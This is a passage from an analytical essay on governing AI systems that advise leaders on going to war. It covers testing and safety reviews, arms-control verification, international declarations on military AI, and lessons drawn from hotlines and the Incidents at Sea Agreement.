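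Cases in which leaders decided against war could also serve as trials. The same project lists more than 2,000 lesser disputes in which states threatened, displayed or used force. If a system made no errors in 2,000 of them, that would rule out a failure rate above about one in 670. But trials are supposed to match the conditions in which the system will be used, and success in a gunboat dispute of the 1880s would be weak evidence of how it would perform in a crisis involving satellites and cyberattacks.

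A fairer test would be whether the software does better than human advisers, who certainly fail more than once in a million times. Even this test requires more cases than history offers. Suppose that human advice is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the software's advice 20 per cent. Researchers would need about 300 comparable decisions for each, and would need to know which were wrong, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

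Müller and colleagues consider that last requirement nearly impossible to meet. If a government launches a pre-emptive strike because software classified troop movements as preparations for an attack, the strike removes the chance to see whether the attack would have come. They contrast this with encryption, which has a clear purpose and recognisably fails when the enemy reads the message. Their point is weaker for narrower predictions. A forecast that troops will cross a border within ten days can be checked if nobody intervenes, and a model that identifies tanks in photographs can be tested on thousands of them. Governments could therefore demand good evidence for many parts of an advisory system, but they would still lack it for how the parts work together and for the final recommendation.

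A computer can run three million simulated crises, but these test the software only against the simulation designers' idea of a crisis. Suppose that 5 per cent of real crises have some feature the designers left out, and that the software fails in a tenth of those. It could pass all three million simulations and still fail in one real crisis in 200, which is 5,000 times the permitted rate.

Simulated trials are also rarely independent. The nuclear decision-making benchmark, for example, used thousands of variations on 151 scenarios. Varying a scenario is a good way to find out what affects a model's answers, but if the scenario has an unrealistic premise, so do all its variations. And when the supplier replaces the model, a strict tester would have to start counting trials again.

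Simulation is better at finding faults than at proving there are none. In one of the briefs Erskine published, Deeks recommends that Australia and its closest intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) test their AI systems with and against each other. These tests might well expose problems that each country's own designers had missed.

### Safety reviews and an independent regulator

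Although nobody can test such a system realistically in advance, Assaad and Williams recommend a formal review by trained experts. The review could end in a decision not to use the system. If it approved the system, it would specify safeguards, and the organisation would have to provide the means to reassess the system later. The organisation would also record the responsibilities of the software and of each person working with it, and train those people.

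The power to reject a system may be the most valuable part of a review. If nobody can state a system's error rate, a reviewer can reject it for that reason without calculating the rate. Without this power, reviewers would tend to just add conditions to purchases that had already gone ahead.

The proposal is much broader than SUBSAFE. Assaad and Williams want reviewers to consider security, trust and legal liability as well as technical faults. They have good reasons, since a technically perfect model can still do harm if its users trust it too much. But requiring a cabinet to trust a system to the right degree is much vaguer than requiring a submarine to keep water out, so auditors would find it harder to tell when someone had broken the rule about trust.

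The reviewers would also have to settle what counts as harm, which is harder for advice on war than for a submarine that might flood. Assaad and Williams treat an unnecessary resort to force as the outcome to prevent, and most people would agree, but a system designed only to prevent it might fail to warn of a real attack. How much of one risk to accept to reduce the other is a political choice. A safety engineer can insist that ministers make that choice openly and record it, but has no special authority to make it for them.

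American nuclear history supports Assaad and Williams's suggestion that an independent regulator should oversee the reviews. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, Congress responded to complaints about this conflict of interest by abolishing the commission and giving regulation to a separate body.

That body licenses civilian reactors. A closer model for secret military work is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee the plants that make American nuclear weapons. Its staff have security clearances. It cannot give the energy secretary orders, but it can make formal recommendations, which the secretary must accept or publicly explain rejecting. Under a law passed in 2024, Australia placed the regulator for the nuclear-powered submarines it plans to acquire inside its defence portfolio.

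A similar board for AI could examine how a defence ministry tests its models, whether it repeats the tests after updates and whether analysts can see the original evidence. It could do this in peacetime, without asking what advice a prime minister had received in a particular crisis. Governments would probably still resist. A nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor for a month while it investigates. But few governments would let an official switch off a source of intelligence during a confrontation, so the board would have to do most of its work beforehand.

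### A minimal standard borrowed from companies

Osoba proposes that armed forces adopt a minimal standard for governing AI, adapted from the private sector. He expects it to encourage a culture of accountability that combines technical knowledge with trained judgement about concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as "fairness" for a company or "imminent threat" for a defence ministry. Because the standard is minimal, organisations could adopt it without first agreeing on a complete theory of safe AI.

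SUBSAFE is some evidence that rules and culture strengthen each other. People in the programme attend yearly training that includes the story of Thresher, so they know what the paperwork is for. Without that understanding, staff may fill in the forms and ignore the risk.

Banking shows how private governance of models can work and how it can go wrong. In 2011, American regulators told banks to keep a list of the mathematical models they relied on and to have each one challenged by competent people who had not built it. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's model review group, under pressure from traders, approved a new model for measuring the risk of a portfolio run from London. The model cut the reported risk by about half. It depended on spreadsheets that employees updated by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the portfolio that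 year.

JPMorgan discovered its mistake within months because it lost money. A defence ministry with a bad model for predicting attacks might not find out for decades. Rules that work fairly well in a company, where frequent results expose poor judgement, could therefore work less well in a ministry. The ministry would have to create its own feedback, for example by recording every forecast and having outsiders score those that can be scored.

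A minimal standard may also be too weak for the most serious decisions. Persi Paoli and Afina argue that oversight of military AI should run from first concept to retirement, through doctrine, procurement and training as well as law. Osoba's standard could be a useful start on such oversight for the many ordinary systems that supply a government with intelligence, with stricter reviews for the few that produce advice on using force.

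### The people who make the system fit

Somebody still has to apply reviews and standards to a particular cabinet office, with its own working practices and computers. Müller and colleagues give this job to integrators, who connect a system's developers with its users. Engineers did this kind of work when they put aircraft on ships. An aeroplane first took off from a stationary ship in 1910, but none landed on a moving one until 1917, and routine landings needed new equipment such as ropes across the deck to catch the aircraft.

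They also describe what can happen without integrators. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed imminent strikes in Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app, in a group that accidentally included a journalist. One official's phone had stored the journalist's number under somebody else's name after an automatic suggestion. The app's encryption worked, but an integrator would probably have asked how the officials could be sure who was in the group.

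Müller and colleagues offer integrators ten headings for guidance, adapted from an earlier guide to responsible work in mathematics. They apply them to an imaginary government that wants an ordinary commercial language model to advise it on whether to resort to force. The integrator would first ask whether anyone can do this responsibly, and whether the existing way of deciding might be better. If the project goes ahead, the integrator would investigate the model's training data, record all its inputs and outputs, and build a separate system to compare its advice with law and military doctrine. There would be a way to shut the model down, and several people would independently verify the grounds for any attack it recommended.

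These are sensible precautions, and most would cost little compared with a war, but there is limited evidence that they work. Müller and colleagues report that people have used the original guide in industry, research and teaching, but nobody has tested the adapted version in a decision about war. The separate checking system would itself need testing.

They acknowledge a more basic obstacle, which is that the users outrank the integrators. Only a handful of powerful people will use the system, too few for the usual experiments that compare versions of a product, and they leave office after a few years. These users can overrule an integrator or fire a contractor. If the safeguards annoy them, they can go back to the public version of the model on their phones.

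Müller and colleagues therefore want governments to treat integration as a safety-critical job, with compulsory training, minimum standards and contracts that protect the people who do it. This would raise the integrators' standing but not give them the authority that SUBSAFE gives its technical experts. The Navy can keep a submarine in port until the evidence is complete, but an integrator who refuses to certify a model cannot stop a president from consulting it.

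## Can arms control reach software that advises leaders?

A government that checks its own AI advice carefully will want evidence that its rivals do the same. Rivals have usually handled such problems through arms control, which tends to depend on verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. For several decades, the United States and the Soviet Union could verify limits on missiles. Nobody has managed to do this for biological weapons, and advice to a leader is even harder to observe.

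### What inspectors learn by accident

Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to run arms races, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the real obstacle is that inspectors can learn things that make the inspected state less safe. A visit that proves a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere if that did not put it at risk. An agreement therefore needs inspections that are thorough enough to catch cheating but leave the inspected state safe, and sometimes no inspection can do both.

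They express the temptation to cheat in a formula. Leaving out the discount for future gains, an agreement can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the cheating state loses if the agreement collapses, *G* is its gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating and the right side is the expected profit.

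As an invented example, let λ be 0.2, *S* 10, *G* 40 and *k* 2. The condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 6, so the other side must be able to detect at least half of all unfinished programmes. Suppose any inspections able to detect more than 40 per cent of them would also reveal enough to make a surprise attack worthwhile. The two states then cannot reach an agreement, although both would be better off with one.

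Asking an AI model for advice costs almost nothing. With *k* at zero, the required detection rate in the example rises from 50 to 75 per cent. But the advice may bring a much smaller gain than a new weapon would. If *G* were 10, the agreement would hold without any inspectors, which may help to explain why Presidents Biden and Xi could promise human control of nuclear decisions without arranging any checks. A government that expected a decisive advantage from AI advice would put *G* much higher. The calculation also assumes that the other side finds out when a secret programme succeeds, but a state could benefit from secret advice for years without anyone noticing.

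Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq shows how serious the trade-off between transparency and security can be. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The security office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have revealed how to reach him. The United States was seeking his overthrow at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

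Inspectors checking how a leader uses AI would face the same problem in an extreme form, because they would need access to the office where the leader discusses which countries pose a threat and when to attack them.

### Which technologies are easiest to limit?

Almost every military technology has some civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two properties determine how much this hinders arms control. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between uses. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky because it may reveal secrets about many other things.

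They applied this scheme to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. These are some of the results:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, recent drones: states can rarely agree on limits or verify them |

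Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the last group, which they call the dead zone. An inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to know its purpose, and states would fear that this access would expose other systems built in a similar way. AI advice on war fits this description well, because the same model could brief a cabinet and draft letters for an insurance company. An inspector might have to read the cabinet's questions to tell the two uses apart.

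However, this placement is an extrapolation. Vaynman and Volpe exclude technologies that only support weapons, such as communications, from their data, and a program that only advises would probably count as one. They explain that states have had little to gain from limiting support technologies and have made no agreements on them. There is therefore no failed treaty on advisory software to learn from.

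### Missiles that satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections the Americans wanted, and the talks failed. Eight years later, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the two countries agreed to freeze the number of launchers for such missiles. Each side counted the other's silos with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

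Coe and Vaynman attribute the change mainly to better satellites, which made inspections unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets. In 1962, American intelligence reported that Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, space rockets stood on well-known launch pads while military missiles were in hardened silos, and analysts could easily tell them apart.

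Both changes probably helped, but they have different implications for AI. If better sensors were enough, arms control might one day work for AI too, provided someone invents a way to monitor software from a distance. The outlook is worse if military and civilian versions also have to look different, because armed forces are now buying commercial models.

Satellites could not reliably count smaller missiles that moved on trucks. In talks on these intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. After 1985, negotiators agreed that inspectors would monitor only one missile factory, using a sensor that could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals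 opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets.

Under the resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival in power in 1985 had helped make the treaty possible. This fits the argument of Vaynman's later book that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries easier, as described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

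Good verification did not make these agreements permanent. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The New START treaty of 2010 let inspectors visit missile bases and count the warheads on a missile they chose. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. Two years later, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's verification measures. The treaty allowed only one extension, and it expired in February 2026.

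### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was more ambitious than SALT I. It banned a whole class of weapons, and most states have joined it. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and much of the work can look identical in both cases.

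The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, along with Britain and the United States, but at about the time it joined, it began to expand its biological weapons programme (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012). Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. By the late 1980s, the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

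In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government publicly voiced its suspicion of the truth in 1980 but could not prove it. Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute at Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. In 1994, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

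The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for so long partly because outsiders had no right to inspect it. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before moving to the United States, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They had in fact ended their offensive programme in 1969, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no way to prove it.

States later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that inspections would not catch determined cheats but could expose commercial secrets and defences against germ weapons. This is a clear example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

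Vaynman and Volpe call the Biological Weapons Convention flawed because of its problems with verification, while Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count biological weapons among the successful absolute bans. The convention has strengthened a taboo against these weapons, and states have very rarely used them since, but it did not stop one of its most powerful members from making them.

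A leader's use of an AI adviser would be harder to detect than a secret biological programme, which needs buildings and staff and can come to light through an accident. Only a handful of aides need be involved, and a mistake would look to outsiders like ordinary bad judgement.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that even good evidence of cheating is enough to make arms control work. It argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations, and that hostile governments will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. The Biological Weapons Convention offers some support for the first point, since American suspicions about Sverdlovsk did not end the Soviet programme. The second point is too sweeping, because the Soviet Union gave up missiles it valued under the INF Treaty.

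### Conditions for success

Lamberth and Scharre compared attempts to control weapons, from medieval bans on the crossbow to recent missile treaties. They found that success depends on whether states want a limit and can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical ones, but states have made more progress in abolishing chemical weapons because those are less useful.

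Several things make a limit workable:

- **Clarity.** A complete ban is easier to keep than a rule with exceptions. Before the First World War, states banned gas released from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without breaking the letter of that ban.
- **Control over one's own forces.** Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. The restraint collapsed after German aircraft bombed central London by mistake in August 1940.
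- **Verification.** States must be able to tell whether others are complying.
- **Few participants.** Two superpowers could settle much of Cold War arms control between themselves.

AI advice on war does badly on nearly all of these. Governments that believe in an AI race will think it valuable, and a briefing paper does not horrify people as a gas attack does. A ban's scope would be hard to define, since a weather forecast or a translated telegram may now involve AI. A junior analyst could break the rule by pasting a report into a chatbot. Many governments can buy or download a capable model.

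Lamberth and Scharre also found that an agreement's legal status makes little difference to its success. States mostly comply because they fear others will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side nearly always led to violations by the other. A political promise about AI could therefore work as well as a treaty, but only if a breach were visible enough for others to respond.

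Maas is more hopeful about nuclear history. In a 2019 article he drew three lessons from it for military AI.

His first lesson is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, partly because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. For AI advice, a norm might require leaders to hear a person argue against any use of force that software recommends. Institutions would find that norm harder to support, because advice gives inspectors nothing comparable to the uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency measures.

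The second lesson is that communities of experts can start arms control before governments are ready. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Some historians think such contacts helped persuade Soviet leaders that missile defences could make an arms race worse, an idea behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. AI researchers could play a similar part, although many of the best-informed researchers work for companies that sell models to armed forces.

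Maas's third lesson is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to the normal accidents that Charles Perrow described. He therefore considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. This complicates his first lesson. Governments have found human control the easiest norm to accept, but if Maas is right, they could follow it faithfully and still have accidents.

### Why talks on military AI leave out the decision to go to war

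States already discuss military AI in several forums, but Erskine and Miller find that these talks concentrate on weapons and have rarely covered limits on AI in decisions to start a war. They call this a regulatory blind spot and attribute it to the secrecy of such decisions, the habit of associating harm with weapons, and a failure to imagine a use of AI that is still mostly a prediction.

The longest-running talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, and a group of government experts has met since 2017. The group adopted guiding principles in 2019, but it decides by consensus, so any one government can block a stronger result. It discusses weapons that select and attack targets, a category that could include some automated self-defence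 systems but not a program that advises a president.

In December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on these weapons, not on software that advises leaders.

The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, also from 2023, calls for legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Erskine and Miller report that 51 countries had signed it by that November, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* later gives the number as 60. China and Russia have not signed.

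Erskine and Miller object that the declaration treats military AI as a weapons issue and singles out the law on the conduct of war. Their criticism is slightly too harsh, because the State Department's explanation of the declaration mentions decision-support systems for defence leaders. A country could apply the declaration's testing rules to software that informs a decision on war. But the declaration doesn't address when such advice could justify using force.

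Governments, companies and researchers hold a wider discussion at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, held in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a short Call to Action that both the United States and China endorsed. The second, held in Seoul in September 2024, adopted a Blueprint for Action, whose 61 supporters included the United States but not China. Of the texts so far, the Blueprint comes closest to addressing the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller point out that it lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI, and that it refers to the UN Charter as well as humanitarian law.

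The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its outcome document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), invites governments, industry and academics to start putting the earlier principles into practice. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and agreed to encourage clear chains of command and to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". These commitments would help with AI in general but do not specifically address advice on going to war.

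The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) was the first REAIM outcome document without the support of either China or the United States, according to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. RSIS was unsure whether there would be another summit. Delegates told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. More countries joined later, and the ministry's list has 45 names. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on it.

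The General Assembly has also looked beyond lethal autonomous weapons. Resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed in 2024, asked for views on how military AI affects international peace and security, with a specific focus on areas other than these weapons. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The secretary-general published a summary of the replies in June 2025. A follow-up resolution that December arranged further informal discussions in Geneva for 2026, but this time the United States voted against it. The nuclear-armed states also declined to support that month's separate resolution on AI in nuclear command.

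| Text | Main subject | Support | Major powers that declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Responsible military AI | More than 50 states | Russia |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI, mainly its use in fighting | About 60 states | China, Russia |
| UN resolution 78/241, 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 votes | Russia and India against, China abstained |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Military AI, including escalation | 61 states | China, Russia |
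| UN resolution 79/239, 2024 | Military AI beyond autonomous weapons | 159 votes | Russia |
| Follow-up UN resolution, 2025 | The same | A large majority | Russia, United States |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Putting principles into practice | 45 states | China, Russia, United States |

None of these texts is a treaty, and none forbids or limits AI advice on starting a war. Since 2024, the talks have moved closer to the subject, but the United States has gone from leading them to voting against them or staying out.

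AMC Insights (2026) proposes that willing states stop waiting for the countries that are building autonomous weapons and blocking consensus in Geneva. They could follow the Oslo process, in which a group of governments and campaigners negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions without the largest military powers. The ban now has 111 members and, in AMC Insights' view, has damaged the reputation of states that still use the weapons. But in 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave, citing the threat from Russia. The method would be harder to use against AI advice, because the influence of a briefing can't be shown to the public in the way that campaigners showed photographs of children injured by unexploded bomblets.

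### Could states check the chips or the procedures?

Supporters of arms control can reply that states could verify something easier to see than a leader's briefing, just as they counted missile silos when they were worried about warheads. The two most promising candidates are computing hardware and the procedures that officials follow.

Hardware is easier to monitor than software because it is physical. Lamberth and Scharre explain that companies train the leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and that only a few countries control the equipment needed to make those chips. States could track large collections of chips, or require anyone training a very large model to declare it. Some cheating would matter less than it does with nuclear weapons, because a cheater would need a great many chips to gain much.

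But using a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Once somebody has published or stolen a model, people can run it on modest equipment, as they did after Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. Training also becomes more efficient. For one standard image-recognition task, the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a model that needed 16,000 chips to train would need only 1,000 three years later, so a fixed limit on chips would soon become ineffective.

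A limit on chips also would not directly control whether leaders use AI for advice on using force. It might slow the development of very capable models, and some governments may want that for other reasons. But the same data centre could serve both a cabinet and millions of ordinary customers, so inspectors could count every chip in it without learning whether a leader had asked for advice on attacking a neighbour.

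Procedures are closer to the real concern. Two rivals might agree that neither will use force on the basis of an AI assessment until trained analysts have checked the original evidence. They could exchange manuals, invite observers to exercises and let visitors interview staff. Faking all this would take many people, and any of them might defect as Pasechnik did, so the exchange could provide some evidence that the procedure exists, but it could not show that a frightened government would follow it in a crisis.

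Anyone checking what happened in a real crisis would need records of how the software was used. A government could log every use and give a neutral body a code calculated from the log. Changing the log later would produce a different code, so if the government ever released the log, outsiders could tell whether anyone had altered it. They could not tell whether officials had also used another model and left it out. The government could keep the log secret during the crisis, but its rival would get no reassurance in that time.

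A neutral inspector with full access could in principle solve this problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust the inspector completely, and few governments would after what the CIA did in Iraq. Lamberth and Scharre identify another drawback of installing a device that reports any change to the software. A routine update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alert and persuade the other side that its rival was breaking the agreement.

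Automated self-defence is easier to regulate than software that advises leaders, because other states can see some of what it does. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels, including how armed ones should signal before they escalate. Each navy could write its own software as long as its ships followed the rules. Vaynman and Volpe likewise recommend managing behaviour when a technology is too hard to inspect, but they acknowledge that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. A navy could also follow the rules in peacetime and load different software before a war.

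## Do hotlines and incident agreements offer a better model?

Confidence-building measures lower the risk of misreading without limiting weapons. They include rules on how ships behave, hotlines, and advance notice of tests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several between 1963 and 1988, when they trusted each other very little. These measures could suit AI because they do not require anyone to inspect software.

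### Explaining an event before the other side guesses

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Washington from Moscow and be translated. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline, which opened that August.

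The hotline connected teleprinters in the Pentagon and Moscow, not the red telephones shown in films. Messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language. Writing gave the translators time and left a record of the exact words.

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet forces might have detected them without knowing their purpose, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Two days later, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria.

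A 1971 US-Soviet agreement requires each country to tell the other immediately about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or about unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each government judges that risk for itself. In November 1979, American officers knew within minutes that a missile attack warning was false, and a government in that position could easily decide it had nothing to report. Brezhnev's angry letter to Carter about the false alarm shows that the other side may disagree.

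Embarrassment can also delay a warning. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Although the two armies had a hotline, India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. Pakistan complained that nobody had informed it immediately, but it did not retaliate.

Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have also had to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile from land or a submarine. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. When Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would still send these notices.

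Advance notice helps only if it reaches the people monitoring for an attack. In January 1995, Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia beforehand, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the incident was. A navy could similarly announce a test of armed autonomous boats in a particular area, but the rival country would have to enter the notice into its threat-detection software as well as pass it to its admirals.

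### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed and crowded each other, and sometimes collided. USS Walker, an American destroyer, hit Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier, killing everyone on board. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which has these main parts:

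- **Signals.** Ships use agreed codes to tell each other what they are about to do.
- **Conduct.** Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Pilots may not stage mock attacks on them.
- **Distance.** A ship that is watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans did not, and the two navies never settled on a number.
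- **Notice.** Each side warns of exercises that could endanger shipping, normally three to five days ahead.
- **Review.** The navies report incidents to each other through their attachés, and their delegations meet once a year to go over them.

The yearly meetings took place mostly out of public view, so officers could discuss mistakes without having to defend their country's honour in the press. The two navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of the Korean airliner in 1983.

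According to the counts scholars usually cite, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. The US Navy has not published a complete series, and the two figures may be based on different definitions.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success in 1985, but other causes probably contributed to the fall in incidents. Relations between the two countries improved in the early 1970s, and Soviet captains were gaining experience of the open ocean. Better relations can't explain why the count was still low in 1983, when relations were very bad, but the captains' greater experience might.

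The 1972 agreement did not prevent two collisions in the Black Sea on 12 February 1988. The American warships USS Yorktown and USS Caron entered waters that the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea, to assert a right of peaceful passage. Soviet officers warned by radio that they had orders to strike the ships, and then two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped them. The two sides understood each other but disagreed about the law, and the agreement covered only the high seas. The next year, they issued a joint interpretation of the rules on passage.

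### When nobody answers

The United States and China also have crisis channels and rules for military encounters, but these have worked much less well. The two countries had already agreed to regular talks on maritime safety when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not take his calls.

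The US and Chinese defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. But Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, the countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have made little use of it since.

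Russia behaved differently a few weeks after the balloon incident, when one of its fighters collided with an American drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. Austin spoke to his Russian counterpart the next day, although relations were extremely bad because of the war in Ukraine. Hostility alone therefore does not explain China's silence.

One likely reason is geography. American and Soviet ships followed each other around the world, and both navies wanted protection from reckless captains. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces happen near China, and Beijing objects to the Americans being there at all. Some Chinese critics have compared crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. A government that thinks this way may see leaving a call unanswered as a useful way to apply pressure.

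### Two boats with nobody aboard

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed confidence-building measures for military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021). These include an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, ways of marking them, areas that would be off limits to them, and greater openness about testing. Two of the briefs that Erskine published make related suggestions for nuclear command. Zala recommends regular talks to agree on dangers and red lines, while Luba Zatsepina proposes exchanging data and doing joint research on AI safety.

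A hypothetical example shows what an incidents agreement could do. Two armed, uncrewed patrol boats from rival navies detect each other at night, six nautical miles apart. Each is heading towards the other at 20 knots, so they will meet in nine minutes.

| Time left | Distance (nautical miles) | What an agreement could require |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 6 | Each boat broadcasts that it is uncrewed and autonomous |
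| 4.5 minutes | 3 | The boats exchange signals announcing their next turns |
| 1.5 minutes | 1 | A boat that has received no answer turns away, with its weapons pointed elsewhere |
| After the encounter | – | Officials call each other and compare recordings |

The shared signal is the most useful of these in the time available, because computers can exchange it in well under a second. It could replace the warning shots that escalate the conflict in one of Deeks's scenarios. A rival might jam or fake the signal, and equipment can break, so neither boat's software should treat silence as evidence of an attack. Turning away is a safer default, although a rival that knew about it could exploit it to chase patrol boats out of an area.

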